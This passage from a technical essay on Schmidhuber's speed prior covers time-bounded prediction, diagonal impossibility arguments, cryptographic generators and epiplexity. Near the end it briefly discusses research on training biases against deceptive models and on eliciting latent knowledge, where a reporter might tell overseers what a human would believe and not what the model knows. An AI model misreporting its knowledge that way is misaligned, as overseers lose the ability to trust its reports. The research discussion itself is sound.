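The last two rows of the table come from loss bounds. At each step the predictor names a bit and then incurs a loss between 0 and 1, which depends on the bit it named and the bit that arrives. The simplest choice is a loss of 1 for each error. A predictor that uses a prior $S$ names the bit with the smallest expected loss according to $S$. Let $L_n(S)$ be its total expected loss over $n$ steps when the observations follow the distribution μ, and let $L_n(\mu)$ be the loss of a predictor that knows μ. Theorem 9 of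 Filan and colleagues states that

$$L_n(S_{Kt})-L_n(\mu)\;\le\;2D_n+2\sqrt{L_n(\mu)\,D_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n),$$

provided that a polynomial-time program can estimate μ up to a constant factor. $D_n$ is the expected value of $\ln(\mu(x)/S_{Kt}(x))$ for the first $n$ observations $x$, and shows by how much $S_{Kt}$ underrates what actually happens.

For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. A predictor given this probability always predicts heads and makes about 300,000 errors in a million tosses. If $D_n$ is 50, the bound limits the $S_{Kt}$ predictor to about 7,800 more errors, less than 0.8 percent of the tosses.

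To show that $D_n$ grows only logarithmically, Filan and colleagues build a decoder for μ. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible output strings, giving each a piece as wide as its estimated probability. The decoder's input bits, read as a binary fraction, narrow down a location in the interval, and the decoder prints each output bit once the input read so far determines it. Every piece contains an input interval at least a quarter as wide, so some input that prints $x$ has a weight of at least a quarter of $x$'s estimated probability. The decoder also runs in polynomial time on typical data. $S_{Kt}(x)$ is therefore at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a polynomial, and the logarithm of a polynomial in $n$ is $O(\log n)$.

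With $S_{\text{Fast}}$, which penalizes length twice, the bound on $D_n$ also includes the entropy of the data, which is $n$ bits for $n$ fair coin tosses. The bound then allows extra loss proportional to $n$, and a predictor that never learns also satisfies such a bound.

If a program $p$ determines the whole sequence, the entropy is zero and the difficulty disappears. In this case, Theorem 12 gives

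$$L_n(S_{\text{Fast}})\;\le\;-2\ln S_{\text{Fast}}(x_{1:n})\;\le\;2\ln 2\,\bigl(2|p|+\log_2 t(p,x_{1:n})\bigr)=O(\log n),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ bits, $p$ takes polynomial time, and correct predictions incur no loss. If we count errors directly, as for $M$, we can drop the factor $2\ln 2$. For the 10-bit program, $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ is at least $2^{-29}$, so the predictor makes at most 29 errors. If $x$ has 300 bits, it gets at least 271 of them right. In terms of observations it learns quickly, even though the calculation at the end takes up to 4.8 trillion steps.

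### Why no method can always be fast

Filan and colleagues prove that no method can calculate a speed prior in polynomial time for every string, a question the upper bounds leave open. Their argument for $S_{Kt}$, given here for an error of 1 percent, goes as follows.

1. Suppose that some program approximates $S_{Kt}(x)$ to within 1 percent in polynomial time for every $x$. A predictor can use it to compare the two possible continuations and name the more likely bit, or 0 if they tie.
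2. Define a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one the predictor names after seeing the earlier bits.
3. A program can print the first $n$ bits of this sequence by running the approximation $2n$ times on strings of at most $n$ bits. A polynomial number of polynomial-time runs still takes polynomial time.
4. The loss bound applies to every sequence that a polynomial-time program prints, and an error of 1 percent in the approximation barely changes it. The predictor therefore makes at most $O(\log n)$ errors in the first $n$ bits.
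5. By the definition of the sequence, the predictor makes $n$ errors. This contradicts the loss bound for large $n$, so the supposed approximation cannot exist.

The program that prints this sequence runs the predictor for every bit, so the prediction time is part of the generation time, as it would be in a world that contains the predictor.

If we keep the numbers, the same argument shows more than the theorem states. Because the approximation may be off by 1 percent, the predictor can name the wrong bit even when $S_{Kt}$ slightly favors the right one. But it can't do so if the right bit has a probability above 0.505. Since the predictor is always wrong, $S_{Kt}$ falls to at most $0.505^n$ after $n$ bits. The program $p$ that prints the sequence keeps it at or above $2^{-|p|}/t$, where $t$ is the program's generation time. Together these give

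$$t\;\ge\;2^{-|p|}\left(\frac{1}{0.505}\right)^{n}.$$

The time therefore grows exponentially with the number of observations. If $p$ has 1,000 bits, then $t$ is at least $2^{84}$ steps after 1,100 observations, which would take about 600 million years at a billion steps a second. Apart from some overhead, $p$ spends all this time running the predictor. The same argument works for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ if we replace $2^{-|p|}$ with $2^{-2|p|}$.

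The argument works for any ε below 1 if we replace 0.505 with $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. As written, the published proof for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ works only for ε below one half. At ε = 1 the claim fails, because the constant 0 then counts as an approximation. Filan and colleagues leave open how far apart the true lower and upper limits are. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$ both limits are now exponential, while for $S_{Kt}$ there is still a gap between exponential and doubly exponential.

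This is consistent with $S_{\text{Fast}}$ needing polynomial time on easy sequences. The sequence that the predictor fails on isn't easy, since printing it includes doing all of the predictor's computation.

The exponential limit also makes sense given the error bound. On a deterministic sequence, the $S_{Kt}$ predictor makes at most $|p|+\log_2 t$ errors, where $|p|$ is the length of the program that generates the sequence and $t$ is the number of steps it takes. If generating $n$ bits takes $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, which is more than any polynomial, the bound allows only about 1,000 errors in a million bits, plus $|p|$. If it takes $2^n$ steps, the bound allows an error on every bit. The predictor thus learns sequences whose generation times grow more slowly than any exponential function, and its own prediction time has to grow faster than theirs.

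The speed priors learn every polynomial-time sequence but don't run in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues point out that the Solomonoff prior $M$ is similar, since it learns every computable sequence but is not computable. More generally, a predictor that learns every sequence in such a class must lie outside the class, provided that a program can run any predictor in the class, reverse its answers and still be in the class. Toby Ord and Tien D. Kieu make the corresponding point about diagonal arguments in computability theory in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*. A contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, which differs somewhere from the function each machine computes.

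### A predictor with a fixed time limit

A predictor can avoid the argument if we choose a time limit for its hypotheses in advance. Vovk's *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences* (1989) studies how to estimate the probability that the next bit is 1 when the sequence comes from a sufficiently simple distribution. Given two functions, α and γ, a distribution is simple if a universal machine can calculate the probability of any $n$-bit string in at most $\gamma(n)$ steps while reading at most $\alpha(n)$ bits of an infinitely long program. If α is logarithmic, γ is polynomial, and both are computable in polynomial time, a single polynomial-time predictor learns all the simple distributions.

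The predictor can run in polynomial time because the number of bits the machine reads grows only logarithmically with $n$, which leaves few cases to try. If $\alpha(n)=3\log_2 n$, the machine reads about 30 bits for a sequence of 1,000 observations. Those bits can take about a billion different values, which is $n^3$. With $\gamma(n)=n^2$, running the machine for its full time on each value takes $n^5$ steps. For $n=1{,}000$ this is $10^{15}$ steps, a billion times the limit on any single hypothesis, and takes eleven and a half days at a billion steps a second.

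We can also build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what this predictor predicts. If the predictor takes $n^5$ steps for each bit, the obvious program for the first $n$ bits of that sequence takes about $n^6$ steps. The predictor need not learn the sequence, because that program exceeds the $n^2$ limit. If we raise the limit to include the program, the predictor becomes slower, and the sequence that defeats it takes even longer to compute.

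The drawback is that someone has to choose α and γ before seeing any data. Filan and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary, and that for many larger polynomials γ′ the predictor fails on distributions that take up to $\gamma'(n)$ steps. $S_{Kt}$ needs no such choice because it covers every polynomial at once. The sequences it has to learn therefore always include the diagonal sequence for a supposed polynomial-time version of it.

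### Putnam's argument against a universal learning machine

The diagonal argument predates both speed priors and Solomonoff's paper. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to define how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the argument for a series of objects that each have or lack some property, which can be written as a sequence of bits.

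Putnam required that, if the objects follow a computable pattern, the probability that the next observation confirms the pattern must rise above one half after enough confirming observations and stay there. The method must also be computable, in the fairly weak sense that for any computable pattern, one can work out how many further confirming observations would lift the probability above one half.

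No method that assigns probabilities in this way can meet both. Given any computable method, we can construct a pattern that it fails to predict. We calculate the probability the method gives to the first object having the property. If that probability is above one half, we make the object lack the property; otherwise, we make the object have it. We then do the same for each later object, given the earlier ones. The resulting pattern is computable, but the method never gives a probability above one half to what the next object turns out to be. Filan and colleagues' proof has the same form, with "computable in polynomial time" in place of "computable".

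Carnap did not think a method should have to learn every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a series in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to consider only laws in which each object depends on a fixed number of objects just before it. But a program can test each position by trial division and print the first $n$ colors in polynomial time, so either speed prior learns Putnam's law with a logarithmic number of errors.

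Putnam believed that scientists can avoid this problem by using what he called the hypothetico-deductive method, in which they keep a list of the hypotheses people have proposed and use the first one that agrees with all the data. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists eventually adopt it for good. Sterkenburg answers that this is a general scheme, and that any specific version of it needs a specific source of proposals, which puts it in the same position as a specific probability function. The guarantee for Vovk's predictor similarly depends on whether the true source is among its hypotheses.

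$M$ meets Putnam's first condition but not the second. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers whether it is good enough that we can approximate $M$ by computation. Anyone who makes predictions this way has to decide when to stop approximating. If they use a computable procedure to decide, the resulting predictor is computable, and by the diagonal argument, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. FAST with the stopping rule for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is such a predictor, and the computable sequence that it never learns takes at least exponential time to print.

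Admitting incomputable predictors doesn't avoid Putnam's construction either. If we admit every predictor whose values a program can approach in the limit, even when there is no way to compute how close the approximation is, Sterkenburg notes that the construction works again with access to an oracle for the halting problem. The same holds at each further level of the standard hierarchy of incomputable functions.

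### A faster computer for the predictor

All these bounds count steps on ordinary computers. In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) ask whether a quantum computer could calculate a speed prior faster. They use a shortened version of $S_{\text{Fast}}$ that considers only programs of exactly $n$ bits for an $n$-bit string and stops after $n^2$ phases. They can't guarantee that its values converge to those of the full speed prior.

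All the programs in this version have the same length, so the calculation only requires counting how many of them print $x$ in each phase. An ordinary computer tries all $2^n$ programs, which takes $O(n^4 2^n)$ steps by the paper's estimate. The quantum counting algorithm estimates the number that print $x$ without trying the programs one by one, and takes $O(n^4 2^{n/2})$ steps. For 40 bits, leaving out constant factors, the ordinary computer needs about $2.8\times10^{18}$ steps and the quantum algorithm about $2.7\times10^{12}$. At a billion steps a second, that is 89 years and 45 minutes respectively. These figures are optimistic because the estimates count only $i$ steps for running a program in phase $i$, whereas FAST allows $2^{i-n}$, but the square-root saving in the number of programs doesn't depend on this.

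The quantum predictor still takes exponential time. Catt and Hutter also describe an algorithm that appears to run exponentially faster than the ordinary one, by sampling repeatedly and averaging. For a given level of confidence, it takes $O(n^4/\epsilon^2)$ steps, where ε is the absolute error. The speed prior of a random string is around $2^{-n}$ or less, so a useful estimate needs an error at least that small. The time then becomes $O(n^4 2^{2n})$, which is worse than on an ordinary computer. They suspect the calculation is at least as hard as any problem in #P, a class of solution-counting problems. This would make an exponential speed-up unlikely, but they have no proof.

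They apply the same methods to an agent that is in effect AIS with the shortened prior. With two possible actions, two possible observations of up to 2 bits each and ten turns, their bound for an ordinary computer is about $1.8\times10^{17}$ steps per action, ignoring constant factors. At a billion steps a second, that would take more than five years. For a quantum version of the agent, which they call AIXIq, they replace the conditional speed prior with a quantity that gives each program the past observations as part of its input, so the program doesn't have to encode them itself. They conjecture that this gives similar predictions, but don't prove it. AIXIq therefore differs from the original agent in its weights as well as in the computer it runs on.

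The quantum counting algorithm estimates the same number that an ordinary computer would calculate, so with enough accuracy both predictors give the same probabilities. In the earlier comparison, for instance, $S_{Kt}$ gives program A 1,024 times the weight of program B, whether the predictor runs for 89 years or 45 minutes.

The odds would change if the hypotheses ran on the faster machine instead, with a quantum computer as the reference machine $U$. If B then took $2^{15}$ steps instead of $2^{30}$, while its length and A's figures stayed the same, B's weight would rise from $2^{-120}$ to $2^{-105}$. $S_{Kt}$ would now favor B by a factor of 32.

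## Sequences that are quick to generate and slow to predict

If modern cryptography is secure, some sequences take much longer to predict than to generate. Cryptographers have designed programs that expand a short secret into a long sequence in a fraction of a second, and nobody knows a practical way to predict the sequence without the secret. The sequence in the diagonal argument doesn't show this gap, because it is also slow to generate. The huge prediction times for FAST don't show it either, because FAST runs every program, and its slowness doesn't rule out a cleverer method that needs only a little more time than the program that printed the data.

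### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes, as in the RSA cipher, is a standard candidate. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition. A polynomial-time program can compute the function $f$, but every polynomial-time algorithm that receives $f(x)$ for a random $n$-bit $x$ has only a negligible chance of finding an input that $f$ maps to $f(x)$. "Negligible" means that the chance falls faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. The algorithm may use randomness and a polynomial-length hint prepared for each $n$.

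A pseudorandom generator $G$ stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits. It is secure if every polynomial-time test $D$ accepts its output about as often as it accepts fair coin tosses:

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(u)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon(k),$$

where $s$ is a random seed, $u$ is a string of $n$ coin tosses and $\varepsilon(k)$ is negligible. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to a condition on prediction. No polynomial-time predictor that sees the earlier bits can guess the next one with a probability noticeably above one half. Jax, a software library for numerical computing, makes its random numbers in this spirit by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

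Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that either exists, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. The claim that these sequences are hard to predict is therefore an assumption, one that modern cryptography also depends on.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* distinguishes these cryptographic generators from another kind used in complexity theory. A cryptographic generator runs quickly and must fool tests that may run much longer than it does. The other kind may run longer than the tests it fools, just as the program for the diagonal sequence runs longer than the predictor it defeats. Of the two, only the cryptographic kind produces sequences that are quick to generate but slow to predict.

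### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

Suppose that a generator is 500 bits long and, given a 128-bit seed, prints a million bits in $10^8$ steps. At a billion steps a second, this takes a tenth of a second. The generator and the seed together form a hypothesis program of 628 bits, so

$$S_{Kt}(x)\ \ge\ \frac{2^{-628}}{10^8}\ \approx\ 2^{-654.6}.$$

This is a large probability for a million-bit string, because most strings of that length have a probability of roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ or less, even under $M$.

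A predictor given the whole program makes no errors, so the loss bound for $S_{Kt}$ reduces to $2D_n$, or twice the natural logarithm of $1/S_{Kt}(x)$. This is $2\times654.6\times\ln 2$, or at most about 907 errors. Counting errors directly lowers the limit to 654. Either way, the $S_{Kt}$ predictor gets at least 99.9 percent of the million bits right. If the generator is secure, a predictor with a practical amount of computing time gets about half of them wrong.

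No efficient algorithm can therefore compute the predictions of $S_{Kt}$, since it would break the generator. The same reasoning applies to any predictor with a similar error bound. Even an estimate of $S_{Kt}(x)$ that was wrong by a factor of up to $2^{400{,}000}$ in either direction would distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, because $S_{Kt}$ assigns them such different probabilities.

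A predictor that knows the generator but not the seed makes fewer errors, but it still needs a long search. It can list every seed whose output matches the data so far and predict the bit that most of them produce next. Each error removes at least half of the list, so it makes at most 128 errors. But the list starts with $2^{128}$ seeds, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. The generator takes about 100 steps per bit, and a wrong seed usually fails within the first few bits, so testing them all takes about $7\times10^{40}$ steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about $2\times10^{24}$ years. A 128-bit generator counts as well designed if nobody knows a much faster way to predict it.

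| What the predictor has | Errors in a million bits | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and seed | 0 | $10^8$ |
| Generator, tries every seed | at most 128 | about $7\times10^{40}$ |
| Neither, computes $S_{\text{Fast}}$ with FAST | at most about 1,300 | more than $10^{391}$ |
| Neither, tosses coins | about 500,000 | about $10^6$ |

The example is consistent with the polynomial time limit for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ on easy sequences, because the seed alone multiplies the constant in that limit by $2^{256}$. The seed can grow with the output under the definition of a secure generator, and the factor then grows exponentially with the seed's length.

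### From a predictor to a generator

A fast, accurate predictor guarantees that some program generates the data quickly. The program runs the predictor and prints each predicted bit, using a list of errors to correct the wrong ones. Recording one position among a million takes 20 bits, so a list of 654 errors takes 13,080 bits. The program takes about as long to run as the predictor. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* describes a more compact method, arithmetic coding, which turns a next-bit predictor into a compressor. Decompression takes only one prediction per bit.

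If secure generators exist, there is no equally efficient way to turn a generator into a predictor. If the program in the example printed its seed before the million bits, its length and running time would hardly change, so $S_{Kt}$ would give it almost the same weight. But a predictor that knows the generator could then read the seed from the first 128 observations and compute each later bit in about 100 steps. Without the printed seed, it would need the search that takes $7\times10^{40}$ steps. Two sequences that take almost the same time to generate can therefore take very different times to predict.

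### When universal prediction can be fast

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that one-way functions are the only obstacle to an efficient form of universal prediction, which they called universal extrapolation. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives an exact statement. A sampler is a polynomial-time machine that turns an input of length $n$ and some random bits $r$ into an output. An extrapolator is given the input and the output, and must return random bits that could have produced that output. The distribution of these bits must match that of the real $r$ to within an error of $1/p(n)$, for any polynomial $p$ chosen beforehand. The extrapolator may use prepared hints and has to succeed only for infinitely many $n$. Such an extrapolator exists for every sampler if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

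We can predict with an extrapolator by giving it the observations so far as the sampler's output, running the sampler further with the random bits the extrapolator returns, and reading what comes next. If the sampler is a universal machine that runs its random bits as a program for $t$ steps, this gives a time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor.

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass connect this to compression in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). For a given polynomial time limit, each string has a shortest program that prints it within that limit. One-way functions exist if and only if, for some such limit, every efficient algorithm gets the length of this program wrong on a noticeable share of random strings.

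The extrapolator's error is an average over all of the sampler's outputs. The outputs of one particular 628-bit program are such a tiny share of what a universal machine prints that the extrapolator could fail on all of them. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* attributes a procedure that works for individual strings to Impagliazzo and Levin and to a 2023 paper by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima, *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a world where some NP problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions do not exist.

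The procedure takes time exponential in the string's computational depth, which is the number of bits by which a time limit lengthens the string's description. A string is deep if it has a short program but that program is slow. The survey's version of the procedure relies on the assumption that even auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist. These are families of functions $f_z$, one for each public string $z$, and each efficient algorithm has to fail to invert $f_z$ only for infinitely many $z$. Such families might exist even if ordinary one-way functions don't, so assuming that they don't exist is stronger than assuming that ordinary one-way functions don't.

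In 2026, Hirahara and Nanashima removed the exponential dependence on depth by assuming that complexity can be estimated efficiently. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program for an $n$-bit string $x$, and $K^t(x)$ the length of the shortest one that finishes within $t$ steps. They assume that some randomized polynomial-time algorithm, given any $x$ and $t$, returns a number between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x)+O(\log n)$ with probability at least 2/3. Under this assumption, a single polynomial-time predictor can predict the output of all randomized programs up to a given length and running time. Its predicted distribution is within ε of the true one, except with probability δ over a random sequence and a random position in it.

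The predictor divides the history into long blocks and gives the completed blocks to the candidate programs as input, so the programs have to account only for the current block. The outputs of an $s$-bit program typically have a total depth at most proportional to $s$. With enough blocks, most blocks have a depth of only about $\log t$, and a time exponential in that depth is polynomial in $t$.

The method needs far more observations than Solomonoff's predictor. For single bits from a 628-bit program with ε and δ both at 0.1, the theorem requires about 63 trillion observations, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Without a limit on computation, about 628,000 are enough. The survey lists closing this gap as an open problem.

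The assumption about estimating complexity also rules out one-way functions. The survey ranks five learning tasks by difficulty, with efficient extrapolation as the hardest. Even the easiest, which requires only slightly better-than-chance predictions about randomly chosen circuits, is impossible if one-way functions exist. Secure cryptography and an efficient predictor for everything that is quick to generate therefore cannot both exist.

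### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that depends on the observer's computing time. They consider probabilistic models that can do two things within $T(n)$ steps, namely draw a random $n$-bit string and calculate the probability of any given one. For random data $X$, the best model $P^*$ is the program that minimizes

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 1/P(X)\bigr].$$

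The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with that model. For $P^*$, the first term is called epiplexity and measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second is called time-bounded entropy and measures what still looks random to the observer.

They prove that the output of a secure generator has almost no epiplexity for a polynomial-time observer, while its time-bounded entropy lies between $n-2-n\varepsilon(k)$ and $n$ plus a constant. Applied loosely to the million-bit example, this means nearly all of the million bits look random to that observer. The Shannon entropy is only 128 bits, because the seed determines the whole output, and the Levin complexity of each output is at most 655.

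The result differs from Levin complexity for two reasons. The observer chooses a model before the seed is drawn, so the model can't contain the seed. The model must also calculate probabilities quickly. A program that draws a seed and runs the generator produces samples with exactly the right distribution, but to calculate the probability of a given string, it would have to find the seeds that produce it. This time limit covers part of what a predictor does, whereas $t(p,x)$ covers only the printing of the data. Still, the definition doesn't count the time needed to find the best model.

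Data can also have high epiplexity, although the proof gives only a weak guarantee. If one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, but the proof gives no example. For actual datasets, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a neural network's prediction error falls during training. They use these estimates to help explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than training on images.

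### Data that nobody encrypted

Natural data rarely seem to be cryptographic, and people predict much of the weather with ordinary computers. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* points out that such predictions are compatible with the hardness results, which concern methods guaranteed to work for all polynomial-size circuits. Nobody has shown that practical learning systems have such a guarantee or can break standard cryptography. Narrower classes can be easy to learn. For example, linear programming efficiently learns any rule that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold.

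The objection is right about how often such an extreme gap occurs, which the seed example doesn't address. The example does show that, if secure generators exist, no polynomial in a program's length and generation time bounds the time an accurate predictor needs. A short generation time therefore doesn't guarantee a short prediction time, however common the easy cases are. Ordinary data also include some hard cases, such as encrypted files and random keys, and there would be many more if Schmidhuber is right that physical randomness is pseudorandom.

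Many natural processes fall between these extremes. In a chaotic system, an observer may not be able to predict the exact state far ahead but can still learn how often different states occur. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. An observer who can't simulate every cell can learn to recognize the moving shapes that emerge and predict where they will go.

Even a gap much smaller than exponential can matter. Finzi and colleagues note that cryptographers have built schemes that rely on gaps as small as quadratic, starting with one by Ralph Merkle in 1978. If predicting some data took the square of the number of steps needed to generate it, a computer running a billion steps a second could generate the data in one second but would need about 32 years to predict it.

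## Why the two costs are confused

A penalty on running time is easy to mistake for a penalty on slow prediction, and the two are the same when the predictor already knows which program produces the data, since it only has to run that program. Someone who has the generator and the seed for the million-bit sequence can predict all the bits in $10^8$ steps, which is exactly the generation time. Anyone else also has to find the program, and the speed prior doesn't count the steps this takes. Descriptions of the prior often obscure this omission.

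### The time we are willing to wait

One popular definition of the speed prior's complexity measure adds a program's length to the logarithm of the longest time we would let it run to get a prediction. This makes the time sound like something the predictor chooses. Under Levin complexity, the earlier 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30, no matter how long we are willing to wait. Under the popular definition, it scores 20 + 20 = 40 if we are willing to wait $2^{20}$ steps, or about a million. The two definitions agree only if we set the limit to the shortest time the program needs, which we find by running it.

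The limit also applies to one program at a time, whereas the predictor has to wait for all the programs it runs.

Schmidhuber's wording can mislead in another way. In the lecture published by Serious Science, he derives the prior from the fastest way of "computing data", by which he means producing the data as output. Readers could confuse this with the everyday sense of computing with data, where the data are the input, as they are for a predictor.

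### Computable and cheap

Filan and colleagues call computability the major advantage of $S_{\text{Fast}}$ over the Solomonoff prior $M$. A quantity is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired accuracy and then stop, no matter how long that takes. Schmidhuber proved that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is computable but gave no bound on the time needed. Filan and colleagues worked out the first bounds 14 years later.

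A far weaker penalty would also make the prior computable. Suppose we divide each program's weight by one plus the logarithm of its running time, instead of by the running time itself:

$$\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{1+\log_2 t(p,x)}.$$

Together, the programs that need more than $T$ steps contribute at most $1/(1+\log_2 T)$. The prior is therefore still computable, because a predictor can run every program for $T$ steps and increase $T$ until the missing part is small enough. In the example that took 80 minutes for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the missing part had to be at most $2^{-36}$. To guarantee this with the weaker penalty, $T$ must be about $2^{2^{36}}$, a number with some 21 billion digits.

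Schmidhuber doesn't think it is enough to require that a universe be computable. He argues that anyone who accepts that computing takes time has no good reason to "stop with the somewhat arbitrary restriction of recursiveness", where "recursive" means computable. He finds a polynomial time limit equally arbitrary. But he means the time it takes to compute a universe, and he says nothing here about how long its inhabitants need to predict it.

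### The two jobs of FAST

FAST appears in the theory both as the process that might be generating our universe and as a method for calculating the speed prior. In the first case, Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who uses FAST to run every computable universe. In the second case, a predictor runs FAST to find the programs that fit its observations and add up their contributions.

The Great Programmer doesn't have to recognize any of the output. Schmidhuber's example is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when it reads coin tosses as its program. No program can print the whole sequence of Ω's binary digits. FAST nevertheless prints the first $n$ digits within about $n\cdot 2^n$ steps, because by then it has printed every $n$-bit string. But Schmidhuber points out that there is no fast way to identify the right string in the output. A predictor faces a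 similar problem, because FAST will print the true continuation of the data along with all the others, and the predictor has to work out how probable each one is.

The slowdown also matters more to the predictor than to the inhabitants of a universe. FAST runs a program $p$ roughly $2^{|p|}$ times slower than it would run alone, which is about $10^{30}$ times slower for a 100-bit program. The inhabitants wouldn't notice even a very long delay between two steps of their universe's history, since nothing happens there during the delay, but the predictor has to wait until FAST reaches the program.

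A better argument that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts the predictor's work starts from Schmidhuber's postulate, which ties the probability of a string to the total time FAST needs to reach it, including the time for all the other programs. A predictor that uses FAST spends the same time searching. We can even define $S_{\text{Fast}}$ using a predictor that approximates $M(x)$ by running FAST and tosses a coin after each phase to decide whether to stop. Its average result is exactly $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$.

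But FAST's schedule is fixed, so the weights stay the same even if the actual predictor finds a shortcut. A single run of the impatient predictor also provides very little information. In the earlier example, the 10-bit program first prints $x$ in phase 20, but 99.9 percent of runs stop within ten phases. The predictor has to do the full 80-minute calculation to find the average over all runs.

Schmidhuber also describes a universe in which FAST does both jobs at once. An observer in one of the universes that FAST computes might build a machine that runs FAST. If the $n$th step of the observer's universe takes time proportional to $n$ to compute, the simulations inside it can be as fast as the original, up to a constant factor. The outer copy of FAST determines the prior, and the inner copy's work is part of the history of the observer's universe.

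### Two reasons for penalizing running time

Schmidhuber's case for the speed prior is a claim about the world. Drawing our universe at random from a prior would require a source of true randomness, which by definition has no short explanation. Running every program avoids this but takes time and resources, so a programmer with large but limited resources would do best to use FAST.

An observer in one of these universes can infer that the programmer had enough resources to compute at least one copy of the observer. The observer can't tell which phase FAST has reached, or whether the programmer is searching for something else and has computed this universe as a by-product. Schmidhuber thinks it is reasonable to assume that the more resources a search needs, the less likely a programmer is to run it, and this assumption leads him to his postulate.

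If he is right, even a predictor with unlimited computing power should use the speed prior. Such a predictor could calculate $M$ as easily as $S_{\text{Fast}}$, but $M$ would assign too much probability to universes that take a lot of computation to run. The penalty therefore can't be there to save the predictor time.

Evan Hubinger makes a more limited claim about the world in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). He expects a prior based on length to predict fundamental physics better than a speed prior, because quantum mechanics has a short description but is slow to simulate. But a speed prior might work well for brains and other things that evolved to use little energy, because saving energy usually means computing less. Here too, the computation that has to be fast is in the object we are trying to predict.

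The other justification is that $M$ is the right answer, but a speed penalty is convenient for predictors with limited computation. This idea comes up in work on logical uncertainty, which is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. One approach is to number the statements, record whether each is true as a bit, and predict the resulting sequence.

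Suppose we know the answers for the first 1,000 statements. A program can store them in a table, which takes about 1,000 bits and 1,000 steps, so its length plus the logarithm of its running time is about 1,010. A 200-bit program that searches for proofs does better only if it finishes within about $2^{810}$ steps. $M$ gives the proof search $2^{800}$ times the weight of the table however long it runs, even though no real predictor could wait for its next answer. The table is no use for prediction either, because it has no entry for the 1,001st statement. The hope is that a speed penalty favors programs between these extremes, which find real patterns in mathematics and finish soon enough to be useful.

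This is a good reason to prefer fast programs, but the penalty still depends only on each program's own steps. The predictor generally has to run a program for a billion steps to find out that it takes that many, and lowering the program's weight afterwards doesn't undo that computation. A time limit would save those steps, but the predictor can also use a time limit with $M$. The speed prior's advantage is that it limits how much weight the predictor can miss by stopping early.

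The number of programs the predictor has to run doesn't affect the weights either. To derive a penalty from the predictor's convenience, we would need to know how much accuracy each additional step of its calculation adds and what resources that step uses. The $1/t$ in the speed prior doesn't come from such a comparison.

### When the program is the agent

AI safety researchers also use "speed prior" for a bias in how training selects a model. Training searches for internal settings that make the model perform well. Paul Colognese, in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), defines a speed prior as a property of training processes that favor programs using less computation. Here the program is the trained model, which reads an input and produces an answer or an action.

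If a trained model deliberates for a billion steps before it acts, a speed penalty on the model counts all of them. In AIXI, the same steps would belong to the agent and would not affect the weight of any environment program. So people who talk about a speed penalty on an agent's thinking are right if they mean a trained model, but mistaken if they apply the same claim to Schmidhuber's prior.

The penalty still doesn't count the training. A model gets the same penalty whether training took an hour or a year to find it. Finding a model can also be much harder than running it. An efficient method that always found the smallest circuit for a given table of inputs and outputs would break secure pseudorandom generators, because it could tell tables built with them from random ones.

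Schmidhuber had applied a similar bias to neural networks before he proposed the speed prior. He used a search procedure almost identical to GUESS. Randomly chosen programs wrote the weights of a network, and the procedure then checked whether the network could classify its inputs. He reports that on several toy problems the networks generalized extremely well to new data. The bias applied to the running time of the programs that wrote the weights, so a network that was slow to classify each input could still come from a very fast program.

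Another proposal counts even less of the final system. Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra studied how to extract a model's knowledge, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. They considered training a second program, the reporter, to answer questions about the model's conclusions. A good reporter would look up the answer in the model's calculations, while a bad one would work out what a human would believe and report that. Penalizing the reporter's computation might favor the good one, since it can reuse work the model has already done. Hubinger objects that translating the model's concepts into human ones could require a much longer program, which might outweigh the time saved.

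### Steps, gates and layers

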